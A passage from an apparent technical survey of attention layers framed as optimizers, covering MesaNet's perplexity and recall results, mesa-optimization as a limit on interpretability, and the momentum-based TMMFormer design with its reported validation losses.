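| Perplexity on government reports (lower is better) | 9.80 | 9.88 | 9.69 |
| Reasoning that needs a long context, % correct | 45.0 | 44.8 | 45.5 |
| Recall of facts from the context, % correct | 41.8 | 39.5 | 52.3 |
| Unscrambling words after 100 examples, % correct | 10.1 | 8.9 | 7.0 |

MesaNet roughly matched the transformer in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, when averaged over several collections of text. It predicted better than the transformer early in a text and worse later on. It also needs more computation per token than other models with fixed memory.

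It falls furthest behind on recall, perhaps because its objective leaves out what recall requires. With keys of 128 numbers, a linear map can reproduce at most 128 unrelated pairs exactly. Beyond that, even a map that solves the objective perfectly has to compromise between pairs, whereas a transformer keeps every pair and can look up the relevant one.

Because each layer's objective is known, a researcher can read off $\hat\Phi_t$. They can also strengthen the penalty or remove an example from the two sums and calculate exactly how the layer's output changes. They don't have to infer the loss from behaviour, so the ambiguity between losses and preconditioners doesn't arise for that layer.

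But training still determines the keys, values and queries, and therefore what each regression problem is about. Von Oswald and colleagues describe this in terms of mesa-optimization, saying that training discovers the objectives but not the optimizers. We can't tell from a head's formula whether it is predicting grammar or the user's mood. A MesaNet also stacks many such layers with feedforward layers in between, and training could still build another optimizer, with a different objective, out of several layers.

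Researchers have also applied ideas from these layers to ordinary training. A linear layer trained by gradient descent computes the same function as linear attention over its whole training history, with error signals as values. In *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026) replaced the linear attention in this equivalence with the DeltaNet and MesaNet rules. The resulting new optimizers for ordinary weights performed about as well as Muon, a recent training method.

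### Layers that imitate an optimizer's update

Another line of work writes down the update rule but not the objective. Gai, Huang and Wu (2026), in *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers*, start from the idea that the tokens $X$ at each layer are the current point of an optimizer, and that attention and feedforward layers supply approximate negative gradients of some energy. An ordinary transformer adds these outputs to $X$, which corresponds to gradient descent. Their TMMFormer adds a velocity $V$:

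$$V \leftarrow \mathrm{LN}\big( \beta V + \gamma\, \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(X + \mu V)) \big), \qquad X \leftarrow X + \nu V .$$

LN is layer normalization. Each layer learns the numbers $\beta$, $\gamma$, $\mu$ and $\nu$. The feedforward layer follows the same pattern. Fixing $\nu$ at 1 gives YuriiFormer, an earlier design.

Trained the same way on web text, 12-layer models reached a validation loss of 3.008 for an ordinary transformer, 2.941 for YuriiFormer and 2.934 for TMMFormer. The designs with a velocity have more parameters, 163 million instead of 124 million. In a separate comparison on short stories, widening the ordinary transformer to 163 million parameters closed only about 40 percent of the gap.

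Momentum accounted for most of the improvement. Versions that rescaled the updates as Adam does gained much less, and one based on Muon did no better than the ordinary transformer on web text. Preconditioning was decisive in regression experiments, but Gai and colleagues suggest that layer normalization and attention already do much of what a preconditioner would do.

The better losses don't show that the layers minimize an energy, however. In a language model that reads from left to right, changing a token alters the attention updates of later tokens but never those of earlier ones. The gradient of a function can't have this asymmetry, which the TD updates for states A and B also had. Such an attention layer therefore can't compute the exact gradient of any energy over all the tokens. The energy is an analogy that helped in designing the update.
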